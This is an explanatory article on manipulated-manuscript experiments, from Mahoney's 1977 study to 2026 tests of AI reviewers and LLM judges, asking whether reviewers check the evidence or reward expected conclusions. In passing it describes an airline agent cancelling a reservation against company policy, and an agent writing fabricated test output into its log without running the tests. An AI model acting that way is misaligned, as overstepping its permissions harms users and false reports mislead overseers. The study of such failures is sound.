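# Do Automated Reviewers Check the Evidence or Reward the Conclusions They Expect?

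## How an altered manuscript can show what a reviewer responds to

In peer review, specialists judge research before a journal publishes it, a conference accepts it or an agency funds it. Editors rely on them to stop work whose evidence does not support its conclusions. Since the 1970s, researchers have tested whether reviewers do this by running manipulated-manuscript studies, which randomly assign each reviewer one version of a paper. The versions differ only in a chosen feature, such as the direction of the result. In 2025 and 2026, researchers ran similar experiments on AI systems that act as reviewers.

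The experiments bear on whether a reviewer notices bad evidence at all, and on whether the reviewer notices less of it when the conclusion is welcome or expected. These two questions are easy to confuse. "Evidence" here means intermediate evidence, which is whatever comes between the question and the conclusion, such as methods, data, calculations, reasoning steps or test logs.

### What reviewers, judges and reward models receive and return

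A human peer reviewer receives a manuscript, usually with instructions, and returns a written report, often with scores or a recommendation to accept, revise or reject. Reviewers seldom redo the work. In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, a review of 52 published experiments on peer review, Boudreau (2026) says that reviewers judge plausibility, rigour and coherence from indirect signals: the choice of methods, the argument and the fit with existing knowledge. That fit depends on the conclusion as much as on the evidence, so reviewers who judge this way are influenced to some extent by the conclusion.

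An LLM judge is a large language model (an AI system that produces text in reply to text) that grades or compares pieces of work. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes its operation as ŷ = J(x, C). Here x is the item under evaluation, C is the context the user supplies (a scoring guide, a reference answer, part of a log), and ŷ is the verdict, which may be a score, a preference between two items or a written critique. The judge can base its verdict only on x, C and what the model learned in training.

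An agentic judge starts from the same material but can act before it gives a verdict. It can run code, open a file, query a database or fetch a cited paper, then use the result in its next check or in the verdict. You et al. call a judge agentic only if at least one step obtains evidence, verifies something specific or reassesses a judgment in light of another check, so five copies of a model voting on an overall score do not qualify.

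A reward model has a narrower output than that, a number for a given prompt and response. Developers use this number to pick the best of several answers or to train another model towards answers that score well. An outcome reward model gives one score to the whole solution, while a process reward model scores each step. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists correctness of the final answer, human preference and task-specific quality among the things the single score can represent. Only some of these depend on whether the intermediate reasoning is sound.

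All of these systems are in use. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers of the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence attached one clearly labelled AI review to each of 22,977 papers, alongside at least two human reviews. The AI review gave no score or recommendation, and the system that produced it could run Python code and search the web. The American Economic Association has given AI a smaller role. In August, Rousseau (2026) told its members in *Annual Elections and Other Announcements* that its journals would use an AI tool called Refine on papers at or near the "revise and resubmit" stage, only to find technical mistakes and not to assess importance.

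Outside publishing, developers use LLM judges to rank models, filter machine-written training data and supply rewards in training. A fault in a judge that supplies rewards does more harm than a wrong grade, because training pushes the next model towards whatever the judge favours. Companies also need to grade AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps by calling tools. A benchmark can compare the final state of a database with a stored correct answer, but Im (2026) explains in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* that a deployed service has no stored answer, so an LLM judge reads the transcript and returns pass or fail.

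### Why agreement is weak evidence of checking

An automated reviewer can often agree with experts, or with a known correct answer, without looking at the evidence at all. Yet measuring that agreement is the obvious way to evaluate one. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, name alignment with human-written reviews as one of the two usual measures for AI reviewers.

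Suppose that of 100 solutions to mathematics problems, 70 reach the right answer by sound steps, 25 reach a wrong answer by unsound steps, and five reach the right answer by unsound steps. An expert who reads every line and requires sound reasoning passes 70. A judge that only compares the last line with an answer key passes 75, so it agrees with the expert on 95 of the 100 solutions. Only the other five show that the judge doesn't check the reasoning, and they lower the agreement rate by just five percentage points.

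Some reward models write a critique before they give a verdict. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that right verdicts often came with flawed critiques, and wrong verdicts almost always did.

Experts are also a doubtful standard for this purpose. Boudreau points out that nobody can observe a paper's true quality at the time of review, and that well-qualified reviewers may disagree because they know different things, so disagreement doesn't necessarily mean bias. Human reviewers who agree may still be biased, and if they go easier on conclusions they expect, an AI system that imitates them closely will do the same and score well for matching them.

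Asking people which of two reviews they prefer does not solve the problem. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews of 124 manuscripts with reviews by well-paid human experts, and both an AI judge and former journal editors preferred the AI reviews. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that editors who have not read a paper as closely as its authors or reviewers cannot judge a review's depth. King and Worthington also checked the claims in the reviews against the manuscripts, which is a better measure than preference, and found fewer incorrect claims in the AI reviews. But a reviewer can miss a fatal flaw in a paper even if every claim in the review is true.

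Consistency is even weaker evidence, because a judge can consistently measure the wrong thing. In one of Im's test cases, an AI agent for an airline cancelled a reservation that company policy did not allow it to cancel. The conversation ended politely, and the LLM judge passed it. That judge gave the same verdict on a second reading 98.2% of the time, but it matched the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2% of cases.

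### What random assignment adds

Experimenters can use an altered manuscript to test what reviewers respond to without knowing how good the paper is, because they know what they changed. They write two versions, identical except for one feature, and randomly assign one to each reviewer. This spreads strict and lenient reviewers, and specialists and outsiders, roughly evenly between the two groups. If the average scores differ by more than chance would produce, the altered feature caused the difference.

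*Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* (Gans, 2026) similarly argues that a journal can compare editorial policies without knowing any manuscript's true quality if it randomly varies who sees an AI report. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS is already running an experiment of this kind, which randomly assigns consenting reviewers to work with or without an LLM (NeurIPS, 2026). This experiment varies the conditions of reviewing, but an experimenter has to vary the paper itself to learn what a reviewer responds to in it.

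AI judges allow a tighter comparison than human reviewers do. A human who had read one version would recognise the other, so each person can review only one. The same model can review both versions in separate sessions, with nothing carried over, so each paper serves as its own control. However, a model's verdict can change from run to run, or after a trivial change of wording. A careful experimenter therefore also includes neutral edits, which change the wording or layout but not the content, to measure how much the verdict varies when the content stays the same.

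Boudreau argues that the attributes of a submission come in bundles and that reviewers read them together, which limits how cleanly an experimenter can isolate one of them. Reversing a result, for example, may also make the paper more surprising or leave an introduction that no longer fits the conclusion. Random assignment shows that the edit caused the difference in scores, but not which part of the edit was responsible, which is a good reason to keep edits small.

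### Two ways to alter a manuscript

An experimenter can test whether reviewers respond to a manuscript's conclusion by keeping the methods and reversing the result. For example, a trial of a school tutoring programme could be written up in two versions, one in which the tutored pupils do better than the others and one in which they do worse. The sample, the random allocation of pupils and the statistical analysis stay word for word the same. If reviewers rate the methods as more rigorous when tutoring succeeds, the methods cannot explain the difference in ratings.

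This manipulation includes no planted error (a flaw the experimenter inserts so as to know the right answer), so it cannot show whether the reviewers would have caught one. A difference in scores also does not prove that they were unreasonable. A reviewer with good grounds for believing that tutoring works may fairly suspect a hidden fault behind a contrary result. Another may recommend the surprising result because they think it is more worth publishing. Ratings of the methods are therefore more informative than the overall recommendation, which reflects both importance and rigour.

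The opposite manipulation keeps the conclusion and damages the evidence. The paper still says that tutoring works, but in one version the analysis leaves out the pupils who dropped out. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, tested AI reviewers this way by planting one methodological or statistical flaw in each of 200 published articles. The experimenter can measure the detection rate, which is the share of planted errors that the reviewer reports, and how far the score falls compared with the undamaged version. One can be high while the other is low. For example, a reviewer may mention the missing pupils in a minor comment and still recommend acceptance, which suggests that the reviewer saw the problem but gave it little weight.

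Detecting a planted flaw means little without a count of false alarms, because a reviewer who complains about the handling of dropouts in every paper will flag that flaw whenever it is planted. Zubeldia and colleagues therefore also gave each AI reviewer a clean copy of every paper and counted the reviewer's unfounded objections.

If an experiment damages a manuscript's evidence but never varies its conclusion, it cannot show why a reviewer missed the damage. The reviewer may have been in a hurry, may not know the statistics, or may have read less carefully because they agreed with the conclusion.

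### Missing an error is not yet bias

Suppose a reviewer reports 30% of planted errors both in papers that favour tutoring and in papers that count against it. This reviewer is poor at detecting errors but shows no bias towards either conclusion. Now suppose a second reviewer, who believes in tutoring, reports 80% of the errors in papers that count against tutoring and 50% in papers that favour it. The second reviewer is biased, despite catching more errors than the first in both kinds of paper.

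An experimenter can tell these two reviewers apart only by planting the same errors in manuscripts that reach each conclusion. They may need different remedies. More time, better training or a tool that reruns the analysis might help the first reviewer. With the believer, an editor might do better to hide the results until the reviewer has assessed the methods.

Very poor detection can also conceal a bias, because a reviewer that misses nearly every error can hardly miss more when the conclusion is agreeable. Equal detection rates near zero are therefore not evidence of fairness. The planted errors have to be difficult enough that reviewers miss some, but not so difficult that they miss nearly all.

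You and colleagues note that when the supplied text lacks the facts needed for a verdict, an AI judge has to rely on what its model already treats as likely. It then favours the expected conclusion (the one it would think likely before seeing any evidence) because it has little else to use. Giving the judge more evidence may fix this. Training may shape a model's expectations. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, suggests that models trained on a scientific literature made up mostly of positive results may have a poor sense of what failure looks like, and so may make worse reviewers. Lee had not tested this hypothesis.

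### Three kinds of falsified evidence

Whether a reviewer could have caught a planted error depends on where the sign of it lies.

Some falsified evidence contradicts another part of the document. The tutoring paper, for example, gives 240 pupils in the abstract but 204 in the main table. Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors of this kind, including percentages that add up to more than 100 and abstracts that contradict the body of the paper. A reviewer can find such errors from the document alone by carefully comparing its parts.

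In other cases, the evidence for a claim is missing. The tutoring paper reports that the result held up when the researchers excluded the two largest schools, but it doesn't include that analysis. An agent record (the log of an AI agent's messages, actions, tool outputs and final report) may include a report that all tests passed but no test run. Because no two statements conflict, the reviewer has to know what evidence should be there and look for it, which is harder than comparing two numbers on the page.

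Evidence that is invented but consistent is the hardest to check. Researchers might invent the pupils in a study but produce tables that add up, a natural-looking spread of scores and text that agrees with the figures. An agent might write convincing test output into its log without running the tests. Close reading may raise suspicion, but it cannot establish whether the evidence is real. That requires asking the schools for their records or running the tests again. Similarly, a false account of a cited paper may fit the surrounding text perfectly, so a reviewer has to open the cited paper to check it.

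It is unfair to call a judge careless for accepting invented but consistent evidence when it had only the text. The criticism is fairer when an agentic judge could have rerun the tests and did not. The same fabrication can be consistent or contradictory depending on what the reviewer receives. A false line in a log contradicts the files the tests should have produced, but a judge that receives only the log cannot see the contradiction.

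## Mahoney's 1977 experiment with identical methods and opposite results

Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, asked 75 referees to review what they believed was an ordinary psychology research paper. The paper had five versions with the same introduction and methods, but the results supported the referees' presumed views in one version, contradicted them in another, and were ambiguous or missing in the rest. Cicchetti (1993), in *The Reliability of Peer Review for Manuscript and Grant Submissions*, counts this among the best controlled studies of peer review. However, Armstrong (1982), in *Barriers to Scientific Contributions*, reports that the journal *Science* rejected Mahoney's study.

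### The fictitious study of rewards

Mahoney chose a topic that psychologists were arguing about at the time. One group argued that rewarding a child for an activity makes the child value it less for its own sake and lose interest when the rewards stop. If so, the popular practice of rewarding children for schoolwork might do harm. Almost all behaviourists, who try to change behaviour by changing its consequences, disagreed and held that reward often increases interest.

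The paper described a fictitious experiment on this question. Three groups of preschool children supposedly played with puzzles and books while raters scored their play over closed-circuit television. After a two-week baseline, one group spent four weeks earning toy prizes for solving more puzzles. A second group had the same puzzles and books but no prizes, and a third had no access to either. After a six-week break, all the children could play with the puzzles and books again for four weeks, without prizes. These last four weeks mattered most because the dispute was about what happens after rewards end.

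Mahoney presented the results in tables and a figure with three curves. In the positive version, curve A showed the rewarded children and curve C the children who had the toys but no prizes, and the data favoured reward. For the negative version, Mahoney swapped the labels and data of these two curves, so that the same gap counted against reward. Because both versions reported an equally large difference, a general preference for papers that find a difference cannot explain why referees liked the negative version less.

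Neither of these versions had a discussion section. A third version stopped after the methods. The other two had ambiguous data. Curve A ended higher than curve C but was falling, so a reader could draw either conclusion depending on whether height or slope seemed more important. One of these versions had a discussion claiming that reward had done no harm, and the other had one claiming that it had. Mahoney could not predict how referees would read such data, so he reversed the labels of curves A and C in about half the copies of each.

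The referees believed the paper was a submission to an edited book on behaviour modification. Mahoney told them the missing sections were still in preparation and would be assessed separately by the editor. An associate editor of the journal whose referees Mahoney used had approved the introduction and methods beforehand, so the study at least looked respectable. Every version had the same references, half supporting behaviour modification and half criticising it, and no version named the authors.

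Mahoney randomly assigned 15 referees to each version and received 67 reviews. Many were careful, some ran to several pages, and one referee worked out an analysis of variance by hand on the invented data. Of the 57 people who answered a questionnaire afterwards, only four had been somewhat suspicious.

### Inferring beliefs from a journal's reviewer list

Mahoney did not ask the referees what they thought about reward. All 75 came from the 1974 list of guest reviewers for the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, which energetically promoted behaviourist methods, and he presumed that they shared its outlook. That is reasonable for the group but may be wrong for some members. One referee who saw no results commented that the study would deserve publication only if the rewarded children's performance got worse. This referee may have doubted reward or just preferred surprising results. Referees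 who privately agreed with the critics would tend to shrink the difference between the two versions, so misjudging some referees' views is unlikely to have created it.

A bigger problem is that Mahoney recruited referees only from the behaviourist side, so his experiment can show that the direction of the result changed the ratings, but not that the referees' theory was the reason. If critics of reward had reviewed the same papers and also preferred the positive version, the preference would have had little to do with behaviourist loyalties. Something else about that version, perhaps that it fits common sense, would have to explain it.

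### How the ratings changed

Referees rated parts of the paper as poor, marginal, adequate or good, which Mahoney scored as 0, 2, 4 and 6. He scored their recommendations on the same scale: 0 for rejection, 2 for acceptance with major revisions, 4 for acceptance with minor revisions and 6 for acceptance without changes. The averages were as follows.

| Version | Reviews | Topic relevance | Methodology | Data presentation | Scientific contribution | Recommendation |
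|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive results | 12 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Negative results | 14 | 4.9 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| No results | 14 | 5.1 | 3.4 | – | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Mixed results, positive discussion | 13 | 5.2 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Mixed results, negative discussion | 14 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

The methodology column is the important one. Referees rated the same methods as slightly better than adequate when the results favoured reward and as slightly better than marginal when they did not. This difference of 1.8 points is a conclusion effect, meaning a change in score that follows from changing the conclusion while the quality of the evidence stays the same. The recommendation also fell, from 3.2 to 1.8. Ratings of the topic's relevance hardly moved, which suggests that referees of the negative version were not simply marking everything down. (Armstrong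 (1982), in *Research on Scientific Journals*, summarises the experiment as if the relevance ratings had differed too, which is a mistake.)

A test of whether methodology ratings differed across the five versions gave F = 1.35, well short of statistical significance. Mahoney had planned to compare the positive version with the negative one, and a planned comparison can be legitimate even when the overall test fails. But that difference was only just significant (t = 2.06, p < 0.05). Mahoney made the same comparison on four other ratings, and none of the five differences is significant after correcting for the number of tests by requiring p < 0.01.

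Mahoney's printed confidence intervals make the estimate look firmer than it is. The interval for methodology, 0.34 to 3.78, is centered on the t value of 2.06 when it should be centered on the difference of 1.8. The other intervals have the same error. Recomputing from the difference and its t value gives a range from just above zero to about 3.5, so the data are compatible with anything from a trivial effect to a very large one.

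Ratings of data presentation and scientific contribution also fell, as did the overall recommendation, but these aren't independent confirmations. Among referees of the positive and negative versions, the methodology rating and the recommendation correlated at 0.94, so they were almost the same measurement. Mahoney suggests a halo effect, in which one overall impression influences every rating. A simpler possibility is that strict referees marked both low and lenient ones marked both high. We can't tell from the correlation alone which explanation is right, or whether referees reached a verdict first and rated the methods to match.

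The version without results gives a rough idea of whether referees rewarded the welcome result or punished the unwelcome one. In their recommendations, they seem to have punished the unwelcome one. Referees who saw no results gave an average of 3.4, about the same as those who saw positive results (3.2) and well above those who saw negative ones (1.8). The methodology ratings show no such pattern, since the average without results fell about halfway between the other two. I would be cautious about both comparisons, because referees of the half-finished paper often gave it the benefit of the doubt. One recommended publication on the assumption that the results and discussion would be as well written as the rest.

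The slant of the discussion section had no detectable effect. For manuscripts with mixed results, referees gave an average recommendation of 0.5 when the discussion defended reward and 1.4 when it criticised reward. That difference is not significant, and it is the opposite of what their presumed views would predict. But this was a weak test, because both averages were so close to outright rejection that an unwelcome discussion could hardly have lowered them further. Several referees reasonably objected to drawing any firm conclusion from mixed results.

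### Why the low agreement figures mislead

Mahoney also reported that referees agreed poorly, as measured by the intraclass correlation. This is 1 when everyone who rates the same item gives it the same score, and about 0 when their scores are no more alike than scores for different items. It was −0.07 for relevance, 0.03 for methodology, and 0.30 for each of data presentation, scientific contribution and the recommendation. When the referees were asked afterwards to predict their agreement, their average predictions were much higher, between 0.69 and 0.74.

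Cicchetti reasons that low agreement in ordinary journals might come from differences between manuscripts or between reviewers, and that Mahoney's controlled experiment makes these explanations less likely. But the coefficients are calculated as if the five versions were five different manuscripts, so they do not measure quite what they appear to. All five coefficients match, to two decimals, the formula (F − 1)/(F + k − 1), where k is the number of referees per version (11 to 13, depending on the rating) and F is the ratio of the variation between versions to the variation among referees of the same version.

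This makes little sense for methodology. The methods were identical in every version, so unbiased referees should have produced a coefficient near zero even if they broadly agreed with each other. The coefficient for the recommendation reached 0.30 only because the results changed the recommendations.

The spread of the raw scores is better evidence that the referees disagreed. Those who reviewed the negative version all read the same text, yet their methodology ratings had a standard deviation of 2.4. The largest possible value on a scale from 0 to 6 is about 3, which would require half the referees to answer "poor" and the other half "good".

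### The misprint in the number of children

An accidental mistake in the manuscript also gave Mahoney some evidence on whether referees checked one version less carefully than another. The methods section gave the number of children as eight but described randomly dividing them into triads, which is impossible because eight is not divisible by three. The intended number was 12, and the results tables showed data for 12 children. Referees who received only the introduction and methods could therefore find one contradiction, and those who also received results could find two.

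Three of the 12 referees who read positive results (25%) pointed out the problem, compared with 10 of the 14 who read negative results (71.4%).

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the results had made no difference to the referees. Thirteen of the 26 referees mentioned the error, and under that assumption all 10,400,600 ways to choose 13 people out of 26 are equally likely. In 220,220 of them, exactly three of the 13 come from the positive group (220 ways to choose three of its 12 members, times 1,001 ways to choose ten of the other 14). In another 25,130, fewer than three do. Together these make up 2.36% of the total. Counting equally lopsided outcomes in the other direction doubles this, to p = 0.047.

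So the finding is only just significant at the usual level. The p-value would have been 0.11 if one more referee of the positive version had mentioned the error, or 0.06 if one fewer referee of the negative version had. Eight of the 75 referees never returned a review, three of them from the positive group. Mahoney also had not planned to measure error detection, and a researcher who looks for patterns after the fact will find some that are due to chance.

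The mixed versions make the finding harder to interpret. In these versions, referees who read a discussion critical of reward caught the error less often (4 of 14, or 28.6%) than those whose discussion defended reward (7 of 13, or 53.8%). If referees look harder for faults when they dislike a conclusion, the first group should have caught it more often. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size in groups this small, but the gap does not support the idea. A chi-squared test on all five groups gives p of about 0.08. The version without results does not resolve this difficulty, because its referees (35.7% of whom mentioned the error) had only one contradiction to find.

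Referees may also have noticed the error without reporting it. A referee who liked the paper may have seen "eight", taken it for a typing mistake (which it was) and left it to the copy editor, while one who wanted the paper rejected had a reason to mention every fault. Whether referees missed the error or chose not to report it, they would be treating the two conclusions differently, but only missing it would mean they had checked the evidence less carefully. The written reviews don't show which happened. One misprint also can't show much about how referees handle serious flaws in a study's design. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a later, larger trial with deliberately planted errors, which tested the question better.

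### Other experiments of the 1970s

Stephen Abramowitz and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on journal review in 1975, before Mahoney's, which appeared to him to be the first. They sent each psychologist one of two versions of a short report comparing the mental well-being of student activists and non-activists. Between versions, they swapped the two groups throughout the results and discussion and changed nothing else, much as Mahoney later swapped two curves.

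Abramowitz and colleagues had an advantage over Mahoney because they recruited referees with different politics and could test whether the same reversal affected the two groups differently. Like Mahoney, they inferred people's views from their affiliations. According to Konnikova (2014), in *Is Social Psychology Biased Against Republicans?*, 800 psychologists received the report, which concerned activists who had occupied a college administration building. Judging by their ties to a society for the study of social issues and its journal, 400 of the psychologists were more liberal and 400 were less so. The more liberal reviewers were three times as likely to respond very favourably when the report matched their politics by portraying the activists as the healthier group.

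The two experiments differ on whether bias affected ratings of rigour. In the earlier one, Abramowitz and colleagues found that politics sometimes biased referees' verdicts on whether to publish, but largely did not affect their ratings of specific aspects of scientific quality. Mahoney's referees rated the same methods differently depending on the results. This may be because Abramowitz's referees believed they were helping to test a closed-ended evaluation form, which may have made them more careful about each item. The borderline difference in Mahoney's methodology ratings may also have been partly due to chance.

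In a 1970 experiment, Goodstein and Brazis mailed members of the American Psychological Association only the abstract of a study of astrology, and 282 replied. About half had received an abstract whose results agreed with common scientific beliefs, and the rest had received an identical one with the opposite results. According to Armstrong's review of research on journals, the psychologists rated the study as better designed and more important for future research when it confirmed what scientists already believed. An abstract contains little evidence to check, so the respondents had to rely heavily on their existing beliefs about astrology, which they had good reasons to hold. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how specialists treat a full paper on an open question.

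Mahoney's follow-up kept the results the same and varied signs of the author's standing. For *Getting published*, Mahoney, Kazdin and Kenigsberg (1978) sent the same paper to 68 volunteer referees from two behaviourist journals, varying two details independently. In half the copies, the supposed author supported the argument by citing their own forthcoming work. Half the copies gave the author a prestigious affiliation, and the other half a little-known college. Cicchetti reports that referees rated the paper as more innovative and more publishable when it included the self-citations, while the affiliation made no significant difference. Mahoney and colleagues noted that none of the four institutions was known for behaviourist psychology, so the famous ones may not have seemed much more impressive to these referees than the obscure ones.

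## The 2010 orthopaedics trial and the errors human reviewers miss

Mahoney's referees had only an accidental misprint to find. Later researchers planted errors on purpose, usually several to a paper, and most measured only how many the reviewers reported. Emerson, Warme, Wolf and colleagues (2010), in *Testing for the presence of positive-outcome bias in peer review*, also tested whether reviewers report fewer errors when a study has a positive result.

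### How many planted errors reviewers report

In 1994 the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* sent its reviewers a made-up trial in which intravenous propranolol supposedly relieved acute migraine. Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues, who described the experiment in *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), had planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in the manuscript. Boudreau lists some of them. The fictitious investigators flipped a coin at midnight to choose the next day's treatment, measured pain on an unvalidated scale, and drew conclusions that their statistical results did not support. The manuscript also contained duplicated tables and misspelled drug names.

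The journal sent the paper to 262 people and received 203 reviews. Reviewers missed about two-thirds of the major errors and three-quarters of the minor ones. 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions, which is the main thing an editor needs a reviewer to judge.

Even so, only 15 of the 203 recommended acceptance. Boudreau argues that peer review would almost certainly have stopped the paper, and that reviewers are better at filtering out bad work than at listing its flaws. If three such reviewers judged the paper independently, a majority would recommend acceptance less than 2% of the time.

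A paper with 23 errors is an easy test of whether reviewers can filter out bad work. Baxt and colleagues also had no error-free version to compare it with. Some reviewers might have rejected even a flawless trial of propranolol because the topic bored them, so the experiment can't measure the evidence effect, which is how far a reviewer's score falls when the evidence is falsified and the conclusion stays the same. Boudreau suggests that the experimenters could have varied the number of errors and included a version with none.

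In Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), editors of the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, took an article they had recently accepted on cognitive impairment and death in older people and, with its authors' consent, inserted eight weaknesses, such as inconsistent statistics and misinterpreted findings. The 221 reviewers who returned a report mentioned about two of the eight on average. Only 10% mentioned four or more, and 16% mentioned none. Godlee and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether reviewers do better when they cannot see the authors' names or when they have to sign their reports. Neither change detectably affected the number of weaknesses they mentioned.

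The largest of these experiments, reported by Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, also used *BMJ* reviewers, sending 607 of them the same three papers over the course of the study. Each paper had nine major and five minor methodological errors. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, the papers were published randomised trials that the experimenters had altered and stripped of the original authors' names. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33% of the nine.

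Some reviewers were much better at this than others. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about failures of peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for the number of major errors found in the first paper. If all reviewers had been equally likely to find any given error, and finding one had not made them more likely to find another, the standard deviation would have been at most about 1.4. The extra spread suggests that reviewers differed in skill or effort.

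Some errors were also harder to catch than others. Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a faulty way of allocating patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who rejected a paper identified this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject it. They were particularly likely to miss certain other errors, including those about the context of the study. Three reviewers who each find 29% of the errors would together find 64% if they missed errors independently, but they would find fewer than that because some errors are hard for nearly everyone to catch.

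Across the three experiments, reviewers reported between a quarter and a third of the major errors. That share depends on how obvious the experimenters made the errors. Reviewers may also have noticed more errors than they reported, as Boudreau points out, because the experimenters could count only what appeared in the written reports. A reviewer who has already found two fatal flaws may see no need to list a third.

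### Whether training helps

Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught package or no training. They concluded that short training has only a slight effect on error detection.

Other trials of reviewer training measured the quality of the whole report, usually through editors' ratings. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review, pooled four trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect, although the trials' results varied and the pooled estimate was imprecise.

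One of the more ambitious attempts to train reviewers paired new reviewers at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* with experienced mentors. In early results reported in the Peer Review Congress' *2009 Abstracts* (2009), the mentored reviewers scored 3.81 on a five-point scale and the others 3.24, a statistically significant difference. But the comparison included only 17 mentored reviewers and 15 controls. By the final report in 2012, which Boudreau describes, the averages were about 3.5 and 3.4 and the difference was no longer significant.

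### Two versions of an antibiotic trial

Emerson and colleagues wrote two versions of a paper about a fictitious trial of antibiotics for preventing infection after planned joint replacement or spine surgery. Every patient in the trial received a dose before the operation, and a randomly chosen half also received antibiotics for 24 hours afterwards. One of these treatments did better in the positive version, while neither clearly outperformed the other in the no-difference version. Both versions had identical methods sections and the same five errors in the same places. The errors were subtle enough that only a careful, trained reader would find them.

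Seth Leopold, the orthopaedic surgeon whose team ran the trial, told Science News for its article *Journal bias* that he had chosen a question on which either answer would be equally likely to affect patient care. Surgeons were already arguing about whether to continue antibiotics after an operation, and if the extra day makes no difference, they can stop giving it. His choice dealt with the objection that reviewers often have good reason to think a positive result matters more, since a drug that works changes what doctors do and a drug that fails may not.

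The reviewers were volunteers for two leading journals, *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery* and *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research*. The journals had warned them that they might receive a test manuscript during the year and had let them opt out, but nothing identified the manuscript as a test when it arrived. In 2008 and 2009, Emerson and colleagues randomly assigned 238 reviewers to one of its two versions, and 210 returned a review.

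| Measure | Positive version | No-difference version | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers recommending publication | 97.3% | 80.0% | < 0.001 |
| Average number of planted errors reported, out of five | 0.41 | 0.85 | < 0.001 |
| The same average as a share of the five | 8.2% | 17% | – |
| Average score for the methods | 8.24 | 7.53 | 0.005 |

The percentages in the first row correspond to 107 of 110 reviewers and 80 of 100. So only three reviewers advised against publishing the positive version, which had five errors.

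The gap in recommendations came mostly from one journal. At *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, 98% of reviewers recommended the positive version and 71% the no-difference version. At *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research*, the figures were 97% and 90%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The combined gap of 17 percentage points is therefore a poor predictor of the gap at any particular journal.

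### Why the error count is the most telling measure

A reviewer could defend the difference in recommendations as a judgement about importance. Leopold chose a topic on which either answer would be useful, but reviewers may still have thought their journal's readers would prefer a paper with a clear finding.

The methods scores are harder to defend because both versions of the paper described the methods in the same words. Leopold argued that even a reviewer who found the no-difference version too dull to publish should have graded its methods no lower. A reviewer might still reasonably mark the methods down a little, because a trial may find no difference if it had too few patients or measured infection badly. The halo effect that Mahoney suggested could also have affected the scores.

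The error count leaves much less room for judgement, because an incorrect number is incorrect whatever the trial's result, and the experimenters knew where all five errors were. Emerson and colleagues had also planned in advance to test whether reviewers would find more errors in the no-difference version.

Reviewers of the positive version reported 8.2% of the planted errors, and reviewers of the no-difference version reported 17%. They reported about half as many errors when the result was positive, but missing most of the errors in both versions was a much bigger problem. If reviewers had treated the positive version exactly as they treated the other one, they would still have missed about 83% of its errors.

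Reviewers who read the positive version reported an average of 0.41 errors each, which means that at least 59% of them reported none.

These detection rates are well below those in the *Annals* and *BMJ* experiments. Emerson and colleagues deliberately made their errors subtle, so the lower rates don't show that orthopaedic surgeons are careless readers. It is safe to compare detection rates between the two versions because they had the same errors, but not between journals or professions tested with different errors.

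As with Mahoney's misprint, the count cannot show whether reviewers of the positive version missed the errors or saw them and kept quiet. The no-difference version had 20 unfavourable reviewers, who had a reason to list its faults, while the positive version had three. Those 20 could account for the whole gap. If the 80 reviewers who favoured the no-difference version reported 0.41 errors each, the other 20 would need to have reported about 2.6 each to bring the average up to 0.85. That is a lot for errors this subtle, but it is possible. It would also fit Schroter and colleagues' finding that reviewers reported fewer errors when they did not reject the paper.

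The remedy depends on which of the two happened. Hiding the results at first may help a reviewer who reads welcome findings less carefully, but a reviewer who notices errors and doesn't report them may only need a form with instructions to list every error found.

The experiment also leaves open why reviewers preferred the positive version. Emerson and colleagues did not ask them beforehand which antibiotic regimen they believed in or what result they expected. Some may have liked the positive version because it confirmed their own practice. Others may have found it more interesting, or may have been used to seeing positive results in print. The trial shows that a positive result changed how many errors reviewers reported, but not that an expected conclusion has the same effect, although positive results are often the expected ones.

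### Famous authors change the verdict but not the error count

In a later trial at *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research*, Okike and colleagues (2016) varied the authors instead of the result. All 119 reviewers received the same fake manuscript, a study of communication and safety during surgery, with five subtle errors. Half also saw the names of its supposed authors, whom Henry's *Study: Peer Reviewers Swayed by Prestige* identified as two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons from prestigious institutions. The investigators chose not to register the trial publicly before it began, according to the study's registry entry, Veeva's *Testing for the presence of authorship bias in peer review*.

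Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016) reports that 87% of reviewers who saw the famous authors' names recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of those who did not. Reviewers who saw the names also rated the methods more highly, but the two groups did not differ in the number of errors they detected.

So a reviewer can rate a paper's methods more generously without checking them any less. Prestige affected recommendations about as much as a positive result did in Emerson's trial (19 percentage points against 17). A researcher who had measured only recommendations and methods scores would have thought the two biases were alike, because only the planted errors distinguish them. This is a good reason to include planted errors even in an experiment mainly about favouritism.

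One weakness of the comparison is that the trial was only a little more than half the size of Emerson's. If its reviewers found errors at a similar rate, the trial had a fair chance of detecting a gap as large as Emerson's but would probably have missed a gap half that size.

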